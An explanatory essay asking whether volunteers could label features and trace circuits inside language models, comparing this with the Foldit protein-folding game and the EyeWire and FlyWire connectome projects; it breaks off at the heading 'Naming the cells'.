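# Could crowdsourced human effort scale interpretability the way it scaled protein folding and connectomics?

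## What would volunteers be asked to do inside an AI model?

Interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network represent and compute. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, learns its abilities from data. Its developers design the training process, but they do not need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and almost never do (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Working out those mechanisms afterwards means examining a very large number of small parts.

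Other sciences have turned to the public for roughly this kind of work. Players of Foldit, an online puzzle game, fold protein molecules into plausible shapes. Volunteers in EyeWire and FlyWire have helped trace brain cells through stacks of microscope images. Some interpretability researchers have hoped that a crowd could do something similar for AI models.

Sharkey and colleagues split the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the descriptions are right. Computers do most of the first step, and volunteers would help with the other two.

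### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron in a model is a unit that takes in numbers and combines them into one number, called its activation. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each neuron has an activation on each token. If a neuron had high activations only on Korean text, anyone could look at a few examples and label it "Korean text". Real neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so no short description covers them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that is active on Korean text, academic citations, English dialogue and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page).

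One proposed cause is superposition. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. On that view, the combinations are what is worth labelling. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, meaning a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions, and is meant to stand for one concept. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy examples. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" stands for mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" stands for misspelling.

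The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. If x is the list of activations at one point in a text, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active (zero or more), b is a constant offset and F is the number of features available. Training jointly reduces the squared error of the approximation and a penalty that grows with the sum of the fᵢ and drives most of them to zero.

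Bricken and colleagues used this method to turn a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with an SAE of about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token. Their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features shown to labellers may miss as much as a third of it.

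An SAE is trained without a list of concepts to look for, so its features come out numbered but unnamed, and people have to label them. Researchers are again disputing whether these features are the right parts to label. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are understandable as they stand, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Volunteers would do much the same work whether they labelled features or neurons.

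A circuit is a group of connected neurons or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to finish about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote features for saying "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is decent evidence that the model had used the Texas step to reach "Austin".

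### What a labeller sees

A volunteer would work from a list of text excerpts. For each feature, Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly, with every token shaded from white (no activation) to orange (strongest). The excerpts for one feature are pieces of web text that start and stop mid-sentence. One is about a huge park and another is about getting somewhere before sunset, but all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The labeller reads the excerpts, guesses what the orange words have in common and types in the guess. The result ("the Golden Gate Bridge") is called an explanation or label, which is a short description of what makes a neuron or feature activate, or of what it does to the model's output.

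Labelling a feature is easy, but the label can easily be slightly wrong because the strongest examples show only part of what the feature responds to. At weaker activations, the Golden Gate feature also covers related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. Another feature from the same study appears to represent transit infrastructure and activates on trains, ferries and tunnels, but it also activates on wormholes and, weakly, on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts. A labeller who saw only railway examples would write too narrow a label and couldn't tell from those examples that it was too narrow.

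Testing a feature on new text helps volunteers work out what it means. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing the insides of AI models, lets visitors type a sentence into a feature's page and see whether the feature activates. Someone unsure whether a feature responds to one bridge or to all bridges can try a sentence about a different bridge.

The same pages show how often the feature is active and which output words it makes more likely. The output words matter because a feature's effect may not match what activates it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John". A human labeller who saw only the excerpts would probably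 leave it out too.

On most of these pages, the box already contains a label. For example, a small OpenAI model labeled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B on Neuronpedia "instances of the word 'explain' and its variations".

### Four jobs for a crowd

Writing explanations is the job that most resembles a puzzle game. Volunteers need patience and a feel for what a set of examples has in common, but no mathematics or programming. Their free-text answers are hard to combine, because two people can describe one feature in different words and both be right, or use similar words but disagree on an important detail. In an early large OpenAI experiment with neuron explanations, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) paid contractors to write some of the explanations as a human baseline.

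Those contractors also evaluated explanations, which is a separate task. A judge compares a finished explanation with the excerpts and gives a vote or score for how well they match. Several people's independent scores can then be averaged into a consensus. Neuronpedia users can either add an explanation or vote on an existing one. Judging seems easier to hand to strangers than writing explanations, but Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, warn that crowd evaluations are often so noisy and expensive that their results are unreliable.

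Tracing circuits is far more demanding. The tracer starts from an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one answer and how they influenced each other. The tracer then reads the excerpts for each important feature, labels it, groups related features, follows the paths between the groups, and finally suppresses a group to see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts. Lindsey and colleagues call their interface fairly complex and say it takes time to learn. Even they got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

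*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) identifies this manual analysis as the bottleneck in using attribution graphs. The paper's forum version repeats a podcast estimate that an experienced tracer needs about two hours per prompt. Its writer had earlier spent several days annotating printed activations by hand. A feature needs labelling only once, but every new prompt produces a new graph, so circuit tracing has no finite list for a crowd to work through.

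The remaining job is to flag features that matter for safety. Templeton and colleagues found features connected with lying, power-seeking, security holes in computer code and the making of biological weapons. A volunteer could page through thousands of features and mark the worrying ones for an expert. But the same researchers caution against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model trained on novels and newspapers will have features for deception whether or not it deceives anyone. Excerpts can show that a feature concerns lying, but finding out whether the model can or does lie takes experiments on its behaviour. Automated methods can also do some of this sorting already. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an AI agent or a simple similarity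 search picked the neurons for safety tests.

### How many features there are

Kim and colleagues say that a typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, and that earlier studies usually inspected around a hundred by hand. A hundred features is 0.6% of the smallest typical SAE and 0.04% of the largest.

Public collections are far bigger than any single SAE. By March 2025, Neuronpedia held over 60 million features and similar units from 11 models (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). In January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced pages for more than 64 million such units from ten versions of Gemma 3, an open Google model. By October 2026 the site listed about 40 models, and in November its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million plain neurons from nine models.

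These totals overstate the work somewhat. About 65% of the features in the 34-million-feature SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet were "dead" (they never activated across a sample of ten million tokens), which leaves around 12 million to label. Many of the other features in the totals come from SAEs that cover the same model repeatedly. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), for example, describes separate SAEs for every layer and sublayer of five sizes of Gemma 3.

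If a person could label a feature in one minute, which is optimistic, sixty million features would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work. No laboratory would staff that, but 10,000 volunteers each giving an hour a week would finish in about two years, or six if every feature needed three independent opinions. That is a plausible amount of effort for a popular citizen science project, which partly explains the idea's appeal.

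The same calculation looks worse when compared with automated explanation. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in the older GPT-2, and by March 2025 Lin counted more than 50 million explanations on Neuronpedia. Volunteers starting now would mostly find features that already have some kind of label.

### What counts as help

The crowd could be volunteers, who contribute unpaid to a citizen science project, or crowdworkers, who earn a small fee per task on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Volunteers cost nothing per label, but somebody has to build a project they want to come back to, and they may choose the interesting features and skip the dull ones. Crowdworkers will label the dull ones, but they have a reason to hurry because they are paid per task.

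Foldit players and feature labellers contribute judgement, which is scarcer than computer time and is the only kind of contribution considered here. Volunteers for Rosetta@home, a long-running protein project, donate computer time instead. The project runs calculations on their home computers when the processors are idle, and the owners don't have to be present.

The question is whether adding people would add reliable understanding at a cost that competes with automation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Ten million correct labels might or might not provide that. Reliability is hard to check because features have no ground truth, meaning no independently established correct answer to compare a contribution against. Kim and colleagues instead use agreement between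 several explanations, but they concede that explainers who agree may share a bias. A language model already writes a passable label for most features, so volunteers would have to add something those labels lack to justify the cost of their time.

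## What did Foldit players achieve, and why did it work?

Foldit players found shapes for some hard proteins that the best automated searches of the time had missed. They solved selected hard cases but did not scale protein folding in the sense of working through proteins by the thousand. AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, later made structure prediction routine. Amateurs could contribute to Foldit because an easily computed automatic score usually distinguished good answers from bad ones. Feature labelling may not have an equivalent score.

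### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, folded into a three-dimensional shape. The sequence of amino acids determines the shape, which determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read sequences easily, but finding a shape by experiment is slow. The usual method is X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow crystals of the protein and work out where its atoms are from how the crystals scatter X-rays.

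Prediction programs try to calculate the shape from the sequence. They rely on the principle that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, estimates that energy as a weighted sum,

E = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k

where each term covers one physical effect, such as the repulsion between atoms that are too close or the attraction of a hydrogen bond. The true shape almost always has a lower E than any wrong one, so Rosetta could usually recognise the right answer if it came across it. The hard part was coming across it. Even a small protein has around a thousand degrees of freedom, and there are many local minima, which are wrong shapes that any small change makes worse.

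Rosetta searches partly by making random changes, and Baker's group ran many of these searches on volunteers' home computers through Rosetta@home. A screensaver showed the volunteers what the program was doing, and some thought they could do better. "People saw that Rosetta was making obvious mistakes," Baker told HHMI (2010), the medical institute that funds his work. His group and the university's computer scientists turned the program into a game, Foldit, and released it in May 2008.

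### How a puzzle works

A puzzle opens with a protein in the wrong shape, and players have a fixed period, often a week, to improve it. The game highlights likely faults, such as atoms that are too close together, holes in the middle of the protein, and water-avoiding parts that stick out when they belong in the core. The main tools are:

- pulling, which drags part of the chain to a new place by hand
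- rubber bands, which draw two parts of the protein together
- freezing, which holds one part still while the rest moves
- "shake", which tries out new positions for the side chains (the groups of atoms that hang off the main chain)
- "wiggle", which adjusts the whole structure until it reaches the nearest energy minimum
- "rebuild", which replaces a stretch of the chain with a differently shaped fragment.

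The game recalculates the score after every move. The score is the negative of the Rosetta energy, rescaled, so lower energy earns more points. Players don't need to know the chemistry behind the energy terms, because they can see almost at once whether a change has helped. If it hasn't, they can go back to any earlier version and try something else. A leaderboard ranks individuals and groups, and group members can share structures and improve on each other's work.

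### Ten blind puzzles

For their first big test, the developers chose ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. They compared the players' highest-scoring model of each protein with the best-scoring model from "rebuild and refine", then Rosetta's best automated protocol, which had the same starting point. Once the true structure was available, they measured how far away each model was. The measure was the root-mean-square deviation,

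RMSD = √( (|x₁ − y₁|² + … + |x_N − y_N|²) / N )

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the positions of the same backbone atom in the model and in the true structure, after the closest possible overlay of the two, and N is the number of such atoms. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre.

The results appeared in *Nature* in August 2010. Players beat Rosetta on five of the ten puzzles and did about as well on three. Rosetta came closer on the other two, but its models were still 5.7 and 5.8 Å from the correct structures, which is basically wrong. Only two of the players' five wins were large. They won the other three by 0.9 Å or less, and one of those winning models was still 5.7 Å off. This is decent evidence that people could beat the program on some kinds of problem, but ten puzzles are too few to tell how common those problems are.

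The largest win came on puzzle 986875, a protein of 99 amino acids. The starting model was 4.28 Å from the true structure, and a strand at the end of the chain was in its neighbour's place. A player had to pull the strand out, which unravelled much of the protein and made its energy worse, then move it into position and tidy up the result. The best player did this over about two hours, accepting lower scores along the way, and finished 1.4 Å from the true structure. Rosetta's search also found some partly swapped shapes but dropped them because their energy was too high. Its final model was 4.5 Å from the true structure, slightly worse than the starting model.

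In the other large win (1.8 Å against 3.7 Å), players picked the one of ten Rosetta predictions that was closest to the true structure. According to HHMI, Baker's explanation is that people can see a hole in the core of a protein and a side chain sticking out that ought to fill it. Rosetta moves the side chain at random and is unlikely to put it there.

Players did much worse when they had to start from an unfolded chain than when they repaired a partly correct model. The tools were good enough to reach the true shape from an unfolded chain, but players often failed to find a route to it.

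Players also struggled to improve models that Rosetta had already optimised. *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players*, by Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues (2011), describes their mixed results in the 2010 round of CASP, a contest in which research groups predict protein structures that experimenters are about to determine. For proteins with known relatives, players did worse than the best methods. For proteins without them, players started from Rosetta's models, where almost any change lowered their score, and they mostly made small refinements to incorrect structures. In one exception, a team called the Void Crushers picked out a nearly correct model that Rosetta had ranked fourth of five, moved a misplaced helix, and produced the best prediction of that protein by any group.

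The developers learned from this to give players a worse starting point. For the last protein in the contest's refinement category, they scrambled the doubtful parts of the model before posting it again. Players could then find improvements, and one of their models ranked first for that protein.

### The monkey virus protease

Foldit's best-known success is solving the structure of a protease, an enzyme, from the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus, which causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Researchers had crystals of the protease but could not work out its structure for over a decade. X-ray measurements record the strength of the scattered rays but not their phases (how the waves line up), and calculating the structure requires both. Crystallographers often take approximate phases from a model that is already close to the real structure, but every model the researchers tried for this protease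 was too far off.

Khatib and colleagues gave the problem to Foldit players as a three-week contest. The protein was a sensible choice because it was fairly small (114 amino acids) and formed a single unit. Players could start from any of ten rough models, whose poor Rosetta scores left plenty of room for improvement. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues, 2011) reports that the players produced over one million models.

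Three members of one team made the decisive improvements in turn. First, spvincent combined parts of several starting models and got much closer to the real structure. Then grabhorn improved the core, and mimi tucked in a misplaced loop. The researchers ran the top-scoring models through a program that tests how well each one explains the X-ray data, and mimi's stood out clearly enough to use. Within hours, standard software showed that it was almost certainly right, and the researchers finished the structure a few days later.

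This is the strongest evidence of what the players could do. The X-ray data came from an experiment and did not depend on Rosetta's energy, so players could not have passed the final test by exploiting a flaw in the game's score.

### Recipes

From June 2009 players could also write their strategies as small programs called recipes, which other players could copy and change. In *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011) tracked recipe use for three and a half months in 2010, during which 721 players ran 5,488 different recipes a total of 158,682 times.

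The most popular recipe was Blue Fuse, which a player called vertex had adapted from somebody else's. It turns down the weight on atomic repulsion in the energy sum, so atoms can overlap and the protein squeezes together. Then it restores the weight, which pushes the atoms apart. It repeats this cycle several times and keeps the lowest-energy structure it has found. The squeezing and relaxing seem to help the protein escape local minima.

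Baker's group had already developed an unpublished algorithm for the same problem, called Fast Relax, which also turns the repulsion down and up in cycles. When they compared the methods on 6,758 models of 62 proteins, Blue Fuse clearly beat the algorithm that Rosetta had used since 2002, but Fast Relax beat Blue Fuse. Part of that gap came from the tools, since Foldit's versions of Rosetta's operations are simplified for speed. When the researchers rebuilt Fast Relax with Foldit's tools, Blue Fuse did better on runs of less than 200 seconds, which included the 122 seconds that players typically ran it for.

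So the players had independently found roughly what the experts found, with a more limited toolkit, though they had not moved ahead of them. Khatib and colleagues found no recipe that produced top models without human help. For instance, a recipe that makes small local improvements is useless on an unfolded chain, so somebody has to judge when the protein is ready for it.

### Designing new proteins

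Protein design is the reverse problem, in which the designer picks a shape and then looks for a sequence that will fold into it. The University of Washington reported in 2010 that Baker's laboratory had made a player's design for the first time the year before, and that it did not work. By the end of 2011 players had helped redesign an enzyme, making it 18 times as active.

*De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues, 2019) reports the main results. Players had a week to turn an unfolded chain of 60 to 100 amino acids into a compact protein and choose its sequence. Starting from an unfolded chain was probably less of a handicap in design than in structure prediction, because any stable shape would do.

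At first, players exploited the score. Their top-scoring designs were long helices with no core, which had very low energies but were unlikely to settle into one shape. A low energy isn't enough in design, because every other shape the same sequence could take must have a higher one. The developers added rules that required a core and penalised other shortcuts, and players switched to compact bundles of helices. The laboratory tested 12 of these bundles, and six folded properly.

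Players had less success with more varied designs. When a new rule limited helices to half of the protein, players designed mixed structures that looked as good as expert work, but only 4 of the 37 the laboratory tested succeeded. Koepnick and Haydon (2019), in *Protein design by citizen scientists*, recall announcing the first of these tests in February 2015 and then having nothing more to report for two years.

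Players eventually noticed a discrepancy in the design tools, which helped show that Rosetta was underestimating the strain in certain backbone shapes. Professional users had not run into this because they built designs from fragments of natural proteins, where such shapes are rare, but players competing for points had found the shapes and used them heavily. The developers corrected the energy calculation and added tools for building less strained backbones. After these changes, 46 of 97 designs worked.

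The laboratory tested 146 designs, and 56 of them folded as stable single molecules. These 56 covered 20 different folds, one of which had never been seen in nature. The researchers determined detailed structures for four of the designs, and all four matched the players' models to within 1.7 Å. *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, a 2021 review, reports that players made more than ten million models, so the laboratory tested roughly one in 70,000.

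### Why one good answer was enough

Foldit could tolerate a huge number of bad answers because the score ranked them automatically. Only 8% of players managed the strand swap in puzzle 986875, so a majority vote would have kept the wrong fold, but the top-scoring model had the strands swapped correctly. The developers could pick out that model without knowing the true structure, and it was nearly as accurate as the best one any player made (1.36 Å from the true structure, against 1.06 Å).

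This changes what a crowd is good for. If each attempt has a small chance p of being excellent, the chance of getting at least one excellent answer from n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of producing an excellent answer, a million independent attempts have a more than 99.99% chance of producing at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, since players copy and improve each other's work, but more players still help even if most of them are bad at the game. Without a score to identify it, the excellent answer would be lost among the others. Projects such as EyeWire, which score people by their agreement with each other, need most contributors to be roughly right.

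Immediate feedback also lets people learn without a teacher. A player can try an odd move, see how it changes the score and remember the result. Only a few candidates later go on to expert checks and laboratory tests, which keeps the cost down.

All this depends on how accurate the score is. Koepnick and colleagues conclude that players can only make creative contributions if the score represents the science accurately, and Rosetta's didn't until they fixed it. The score's accuracy still varies by type of puzzle. In *Foldit Players Help Model a Spider Toxin for Pain Therapy* (2025), beta_helix, a member of Foldit's staff, says that the top-scoring models were the best in puzzles based on electron microscope images, but that this hasn't been true of every other kind of puzzle.

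Feature labels have no equivalent of the Rosetta energy. Nothing in physics determines whether "the Golden Gate Bridge" is a better label than "famous bridges". Researchers can score labels automatically, but people competing on those scores would probably find flaws in the scores as quickly as Foldit players found flaws in Rosetta's.

### Who did the work

The 2010 paper credited more than 57,000 players, but far fewer were active at any time. In a 2020 interview, *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker spoke of several hundred people playing at once. By 2021 most of the scientific puzzles had fewer than 100 active players at a time. The 56 successful designs came from 36 players, one of whom made ten. Koepnick and colleagues point out that this is a fairly broad spread, but it still covers only dozens of people. The large sign-up seems to have mattered mainly because it turned up a small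 number of talented players who kept coming back.

Few of the players were scientists. According to HHMI, the top five solo players whom Baker's team contacted reported having studied no biochemistry beyond high school, although some top players spent six hours or more on a single puzzle. Players became experts by playing, and experience with prediction puzzles later helped them design proteins. Teams divided the work, with some members specialising in the early stages of a puzzle and others in the finishing touches.

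In a survey, many players said they wanted to contribute to science. Others cared more about points and rank, the company of other players, or the pleasure of exploring protein shapes. These motives could conflict. Koepnick and Haydon say that players grew bored with helix bundles but kept making them because nothing else scored as well.

### After AlphaFold

In late 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures far more accurately than any other entry in the CASP competition. A player named maithra asked on the Foldit forum, "Shall we stop folding proteins?" DeepMind published the method and released its code in July 2021. CoSeC's *AlphaFold Revolution for Crystallographic Software* (2022) described AlphaFold's effect on the programs that scientists use to determine structures as "significant, if not devastating".

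DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have built up over decades, rather than on solutions from amateurs. The archive now contains more than 200,000 structures, according to Folding@home, another volunteer computing project. Its data came from the same kind of experiment that could check a Foldit player's answer, and AlphaFold used that data to make most Foldit playing unnecessary. Other crowd projects may face the same problem, since a task with many verified answers is a good task to automate.

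Foldit was already moving from prediction to design by then, and its developers added AlphaFold to the game in 2021. Players can submit a design and see the shape AlphaFold predicts and its confidence in that prediction. In *The AlphaFold prediction tool in Foldit*, bkoep reviewed the designs that the laboratory had tested by 2019, of which about 38% had worked. Rejecting every design with a confidence below 80% would have raised the success rate to over 60% and still kept 50 of the 56 successes. AlphaFold's confidence doesn't count towards a player's score, and the two measures can conflict. One player loaded a prediction with 89% confidence and tidied it up with the usual tools, and Foldit then reported several new faults.

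Much of the players' recent work is repairing published structures, many of which contain errors. An automatic service called PDB-REDO corrects the errors it can fix safely. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) describes 58 puzzles in which players worked on structures that were still poor. Players submitted an average of about 80,000 solutions per puzzle. Software grouped similar solutions, sent the 100 best to PDB-REDO and selected a winner.

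Starting PDB-REDO from the players' model instead of the published one gave better overall quality in 43 of the 58 cases. But the fit to the experimental data showed no clear trend, improving significantly in four cases and worsening significantly in four. So players mostly improved the structures' physical plausibility, which Foldit's score strongly rewards. PDB-REDO now checks the fit before it accepts a player's model. Some winning solutions came entirely from scripts and automatic tools, so software could probably take over part of this job too.

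Players also remain useful where the data are poor. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, wanted to see how a modified spider toxin attaches to a channel involved in pain, but their microscope image was too blurred at the crucial spot for the standard methods. In the first Foldit puzzle, players had trouble keeping the toxin's internal bonds intact. The researchers added constraints to protect the bonds, and players produced a usable model in the second puzzle.

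In the newest kind of puzzle, players design small drug-like molecules. *Drugit* (2025) reports ten rounds aimed at one human protein, in which players proposed several thousand molecules. Computer checks and a panel of experts narrowed these down, chemists synthesized some of them, and one bound to the protein as its designer had intended. Because experts had to do some of the sorting, each proposal takes more work to judge than a protein fold. In spring 2026 players were on their sixth round of designs for each of two harder targets, LRH-1 and SF-1, proteins that switch genes on and off and are linked to several cancers.

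## How did volunteers help map brains in EyeWire and FlyWire?

A connectome is a wiring diagram of a brain or part of one. To make one, researchers photograph very thin layers of brain tissue with an electron microscope, then follow the branches of each brain cell from one image to the next. Software does most of the tracing, but people have to find and correct its mistakes. Researchers call this work proofreading.

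EyeWire, a game launched in 2012, split the work of tracing neurons into small tasks for anyone who signed up. FlyWire later let a few of EyeWire's best players edit whole cells alongside research groups and paid staff. Each FlyWire volunteer edited far more cells than each EyeWire player, but volunteers did only a small part of FlyWire's work. By 2026, software trained on people's corrections was about as accurate as experts at some of the decisions involved.

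### EyeWire's cubes

Sebastian Seung's laboratory, then at MIT, built EyeWire to map cells in a block of mouse retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (Kim, Greene and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. The researchers trained a neural network on hand-traced images to recognise the boundaries between cells. Software then used those boundaries to divide the block into three-dimensional pieces, small enough that each ideally lay inside one cell, which left each cell split into many pieces. Players then joined the pieces that belonged to the same cell.

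A player received a small cube of the block, 256 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) along each side. The cube came with a seed, a coloured part of one cell. The player moved through the cube one slice at a time and clicked on whatever seemed to belong to the same cell. Each click turned a whole piece blue, and a 3D view showed the branch as it grew. The player then pressed "Submit", got a score and went on to another cube.

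Typically 5 to 10 players coloured each cube. Software combined their answers into a consensus by taking a vote on every piece. A program called the spawner then checked the consensus for branches that left the cube. For each exit, it made a new cube with a new seed and added it to the queue, so the reconstruction of the cell grew from cube to cube. A whole cell ran through thousands of cubes.

Dividing the huge job into cubes created tasks that newcomers could start after a short tutorial. It also removed a lot of useful context, because players could not see how their cube fitted into the whole cell while colouring it.

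### Scoring by agreement

EyeWire gave high scores to players who coloured the same pieces as other players. It had no correct colouring to compare theirs with and no formula for a colouring's quality, whereas Foldit could score an answer by its energy.

Rewarding players for agreeing with each other usually rewarded accuracy, because the image was the main thing they had in common. All of them could see where a branch really continued, while a careless click could land anywhere. So the pieces that most players chose were usually right, and the easiest way to agree with the others was to colour carefully.

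The same reasoning explains why the consensus was better than its members. Suppose each of n players (an odd number) judges a piece correctly with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k players out of n. If p is 0.8, five players get the piece right 94% of the time and nine players 98% of the time. In practice, on one cell that the researchers used to compare 5,881 players, the consensus was much more accurate than any individual.

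Majority voting lowers accuracy when most people make the same mistake. If each person has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and a majority of nine only 27%. EyeWire had this kind of problem with starburst cells, which have very thin branches. The branches sometimes seemed to stop when they actually continued, and dark patches inside them looked like cell boundaries. Novices tended to end the branches too early. Experts knew that most cubes don't contain the end of a branch, so they searched harder for the continuation.

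EyeWire therefore let laboratory experts overrule the consensus of players' votes. The experts took turns playing GrimReaper, a special player who could see the whole cell while cutting off false branches and extending those that had stopped too soon. Ordinary players helped by checking an overview of the cells under construction, where a false branch becomes obvious once it is long enough, and reporting what they found by chat or email.

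Each week the researchers compared every player's work with the consensus as corrected by GrimReaper, and they gave less accurate players less weight in later votes. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of what a player coloured that belonged to the cell, and recall, the share of the cell that the player coloured. Because the standard came partly from the players' own work, the comparison couldn't reveal a shared mistake that GrimReaper also missed. But before their votes counted, players had practised on tutorial cubes that an expert had coloured, with feedback after every click.

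Volunteers coloured each cube by selecting from the same set of pieces, so software could count their votes on each piece, which it can't do with free-text feature labels.

### Players and laboratory staff

By 2014 more than 100,000 people from over 130 countries had registered for EyeWire, and the great majority had no formal training in neuroscience. The top 100 players had completed about half of the cubes.

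Those players had become good through practice. The researchers followed 208 people who had each submitted at least 500 cubes and found that precision and recall rose over hundreds of cubes, or tens of hours of play. The most accurate players had often done thousands of cubes. The researchers note that earlier successes in crowdsourced image analysis had involved tasks that needed much less training.

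The laboratory also employed about half a dozen part-time workers at a time to trace cells with a more sophisticated version of the same software. They trained for 40 to 50 hours before their work counted, and they usually kept improving for months or even years. They traced cells better than professional neuroscientists who had never done it, so the skill came mostly from practice rather than knowledge of the brain.

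The staff worked on blocks about 100 times larger than a cube, with two people to a block instead of 5 to 10. Software flagged where the two disagreed, and one of them or a third worker settled each disagreement. Most came from carelessness and were easy to resolve.

Of the 79 starburst cells in the 2014 paper, laboratory workers traced 59 and players traced 29, including nine that both traced. Players had to pass a set of tutorial cubes, the "Starburst Challenge", before working on these cells. Those who passed eventually took over most of the starburst tracing, and GrimReaper had to correct only 8% of their cubes.

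The staff then moved on to 195 bipolar cells, which carry signals into the network that includes the starburst cells. The bipolar cells have irregular shapes and were poorly stained, and a cube showed too little of their surroundings for either volunteers or experts to trace them accurately. Adding more voters would not have fixed this, so the laboratory traced the cells in its larger blocks without the players.

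Researchers used the completed cells to propose an answer to a 50-year-old question about how the retina detects motion. Slower-responding bipolar cells tend to connect near the centre of a starburst cell, and faster ones further out. Signals from an object moving outwards can therefore arrive together and add up, while signals from one moving inwards arrive at different times.

Kim and colleagues argue that a crowd is wise only if the project works at "amplifying the expert voices within the crowd" and helps individuals become experts. They explicitly reject the idea that crowd wisdom should replace experts. Their view seems right for this task, given how much EyeWire depended on weighted votes, an elite group and expert corrections.

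### FlyWire

Seung's group, by then at Princeton, and its collaborators launched FlyWire in 2019 to map the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. They used electron microscope images that another team had made public. Software again produced a first reconstruction, but people now corrected it cell by cell instead of assembling each cell from tiny pieces.

A FlyWire user examines a cell in three dimensions and looks for two kinds of mistake. In a split error, the software has divided one cell into separate segments, which the user joins. In a merge error, it has fused different cells, which the user cuts apart. Users mark a cell as complete when it is good enough to analyse, but anyone with access can still correct it later.

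Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reported the result, a connectome of 139,255 brain cells and about 54.5 million connections between them. They estimate the human effort from the number of edits and the average time per edit:

3,013,513 edits × 79 seconds ≈ 66,000 hours ≈ 33 person-years

at 2,000 working hours a year. The researchers call this a rough estimate, since people worked in different ways and often analysed cells while correcting them.

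Fruit fly laboratories did much of the early proofreading, on cells they wanted to study. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge, which included staff from the companies SixEleven and Ariadne, did most of the rest. They started with every segment in the central brain that contained a cell nucleus, then worked through the remaining segments from most to fewest connections, down to a set minimum. When FlyWire passed its 100,000th cell, it counted 138 users with more than 1,000 edits each, contributions from over 50 laboratories, and 16 volunteers.

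FlyWire invited the top 100 EyeWire players to try its new system. They practised on a copy of the data, and a coordinator tested them before they could edit the real map. Seventeen people qualified in the first year. By April 2023 they had proofread 16,316 cells and labelled 21,151, according to FlyWire (2023).

The volunteers proofread an average of 960 cells each, a total equal to about 12% of the cells in the finished connectome. Their share of the labour was probably smaller, because they began in the optic lobes, the parts of the fly's brain that process vision. Cells there have an average of 0.69 mm of branches, compared with 2.13 mm in the central brain.

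The volunteers first proofread all 143 cells that send signals to one particular cell, which took them less than a month. The next set had 688 cells and took about another month. After that, they could press a button to get a new cell, and eventually they looked for cells that interested them.

One volunteer, Krzysztof Kruk, wrote plugins that made it easier to label cells and organise the display, and he is an author of the 2024 paper. Volunteers also contributed heavily to a guide to optic lobe cells that professional researchers have used.

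### Naming the cells

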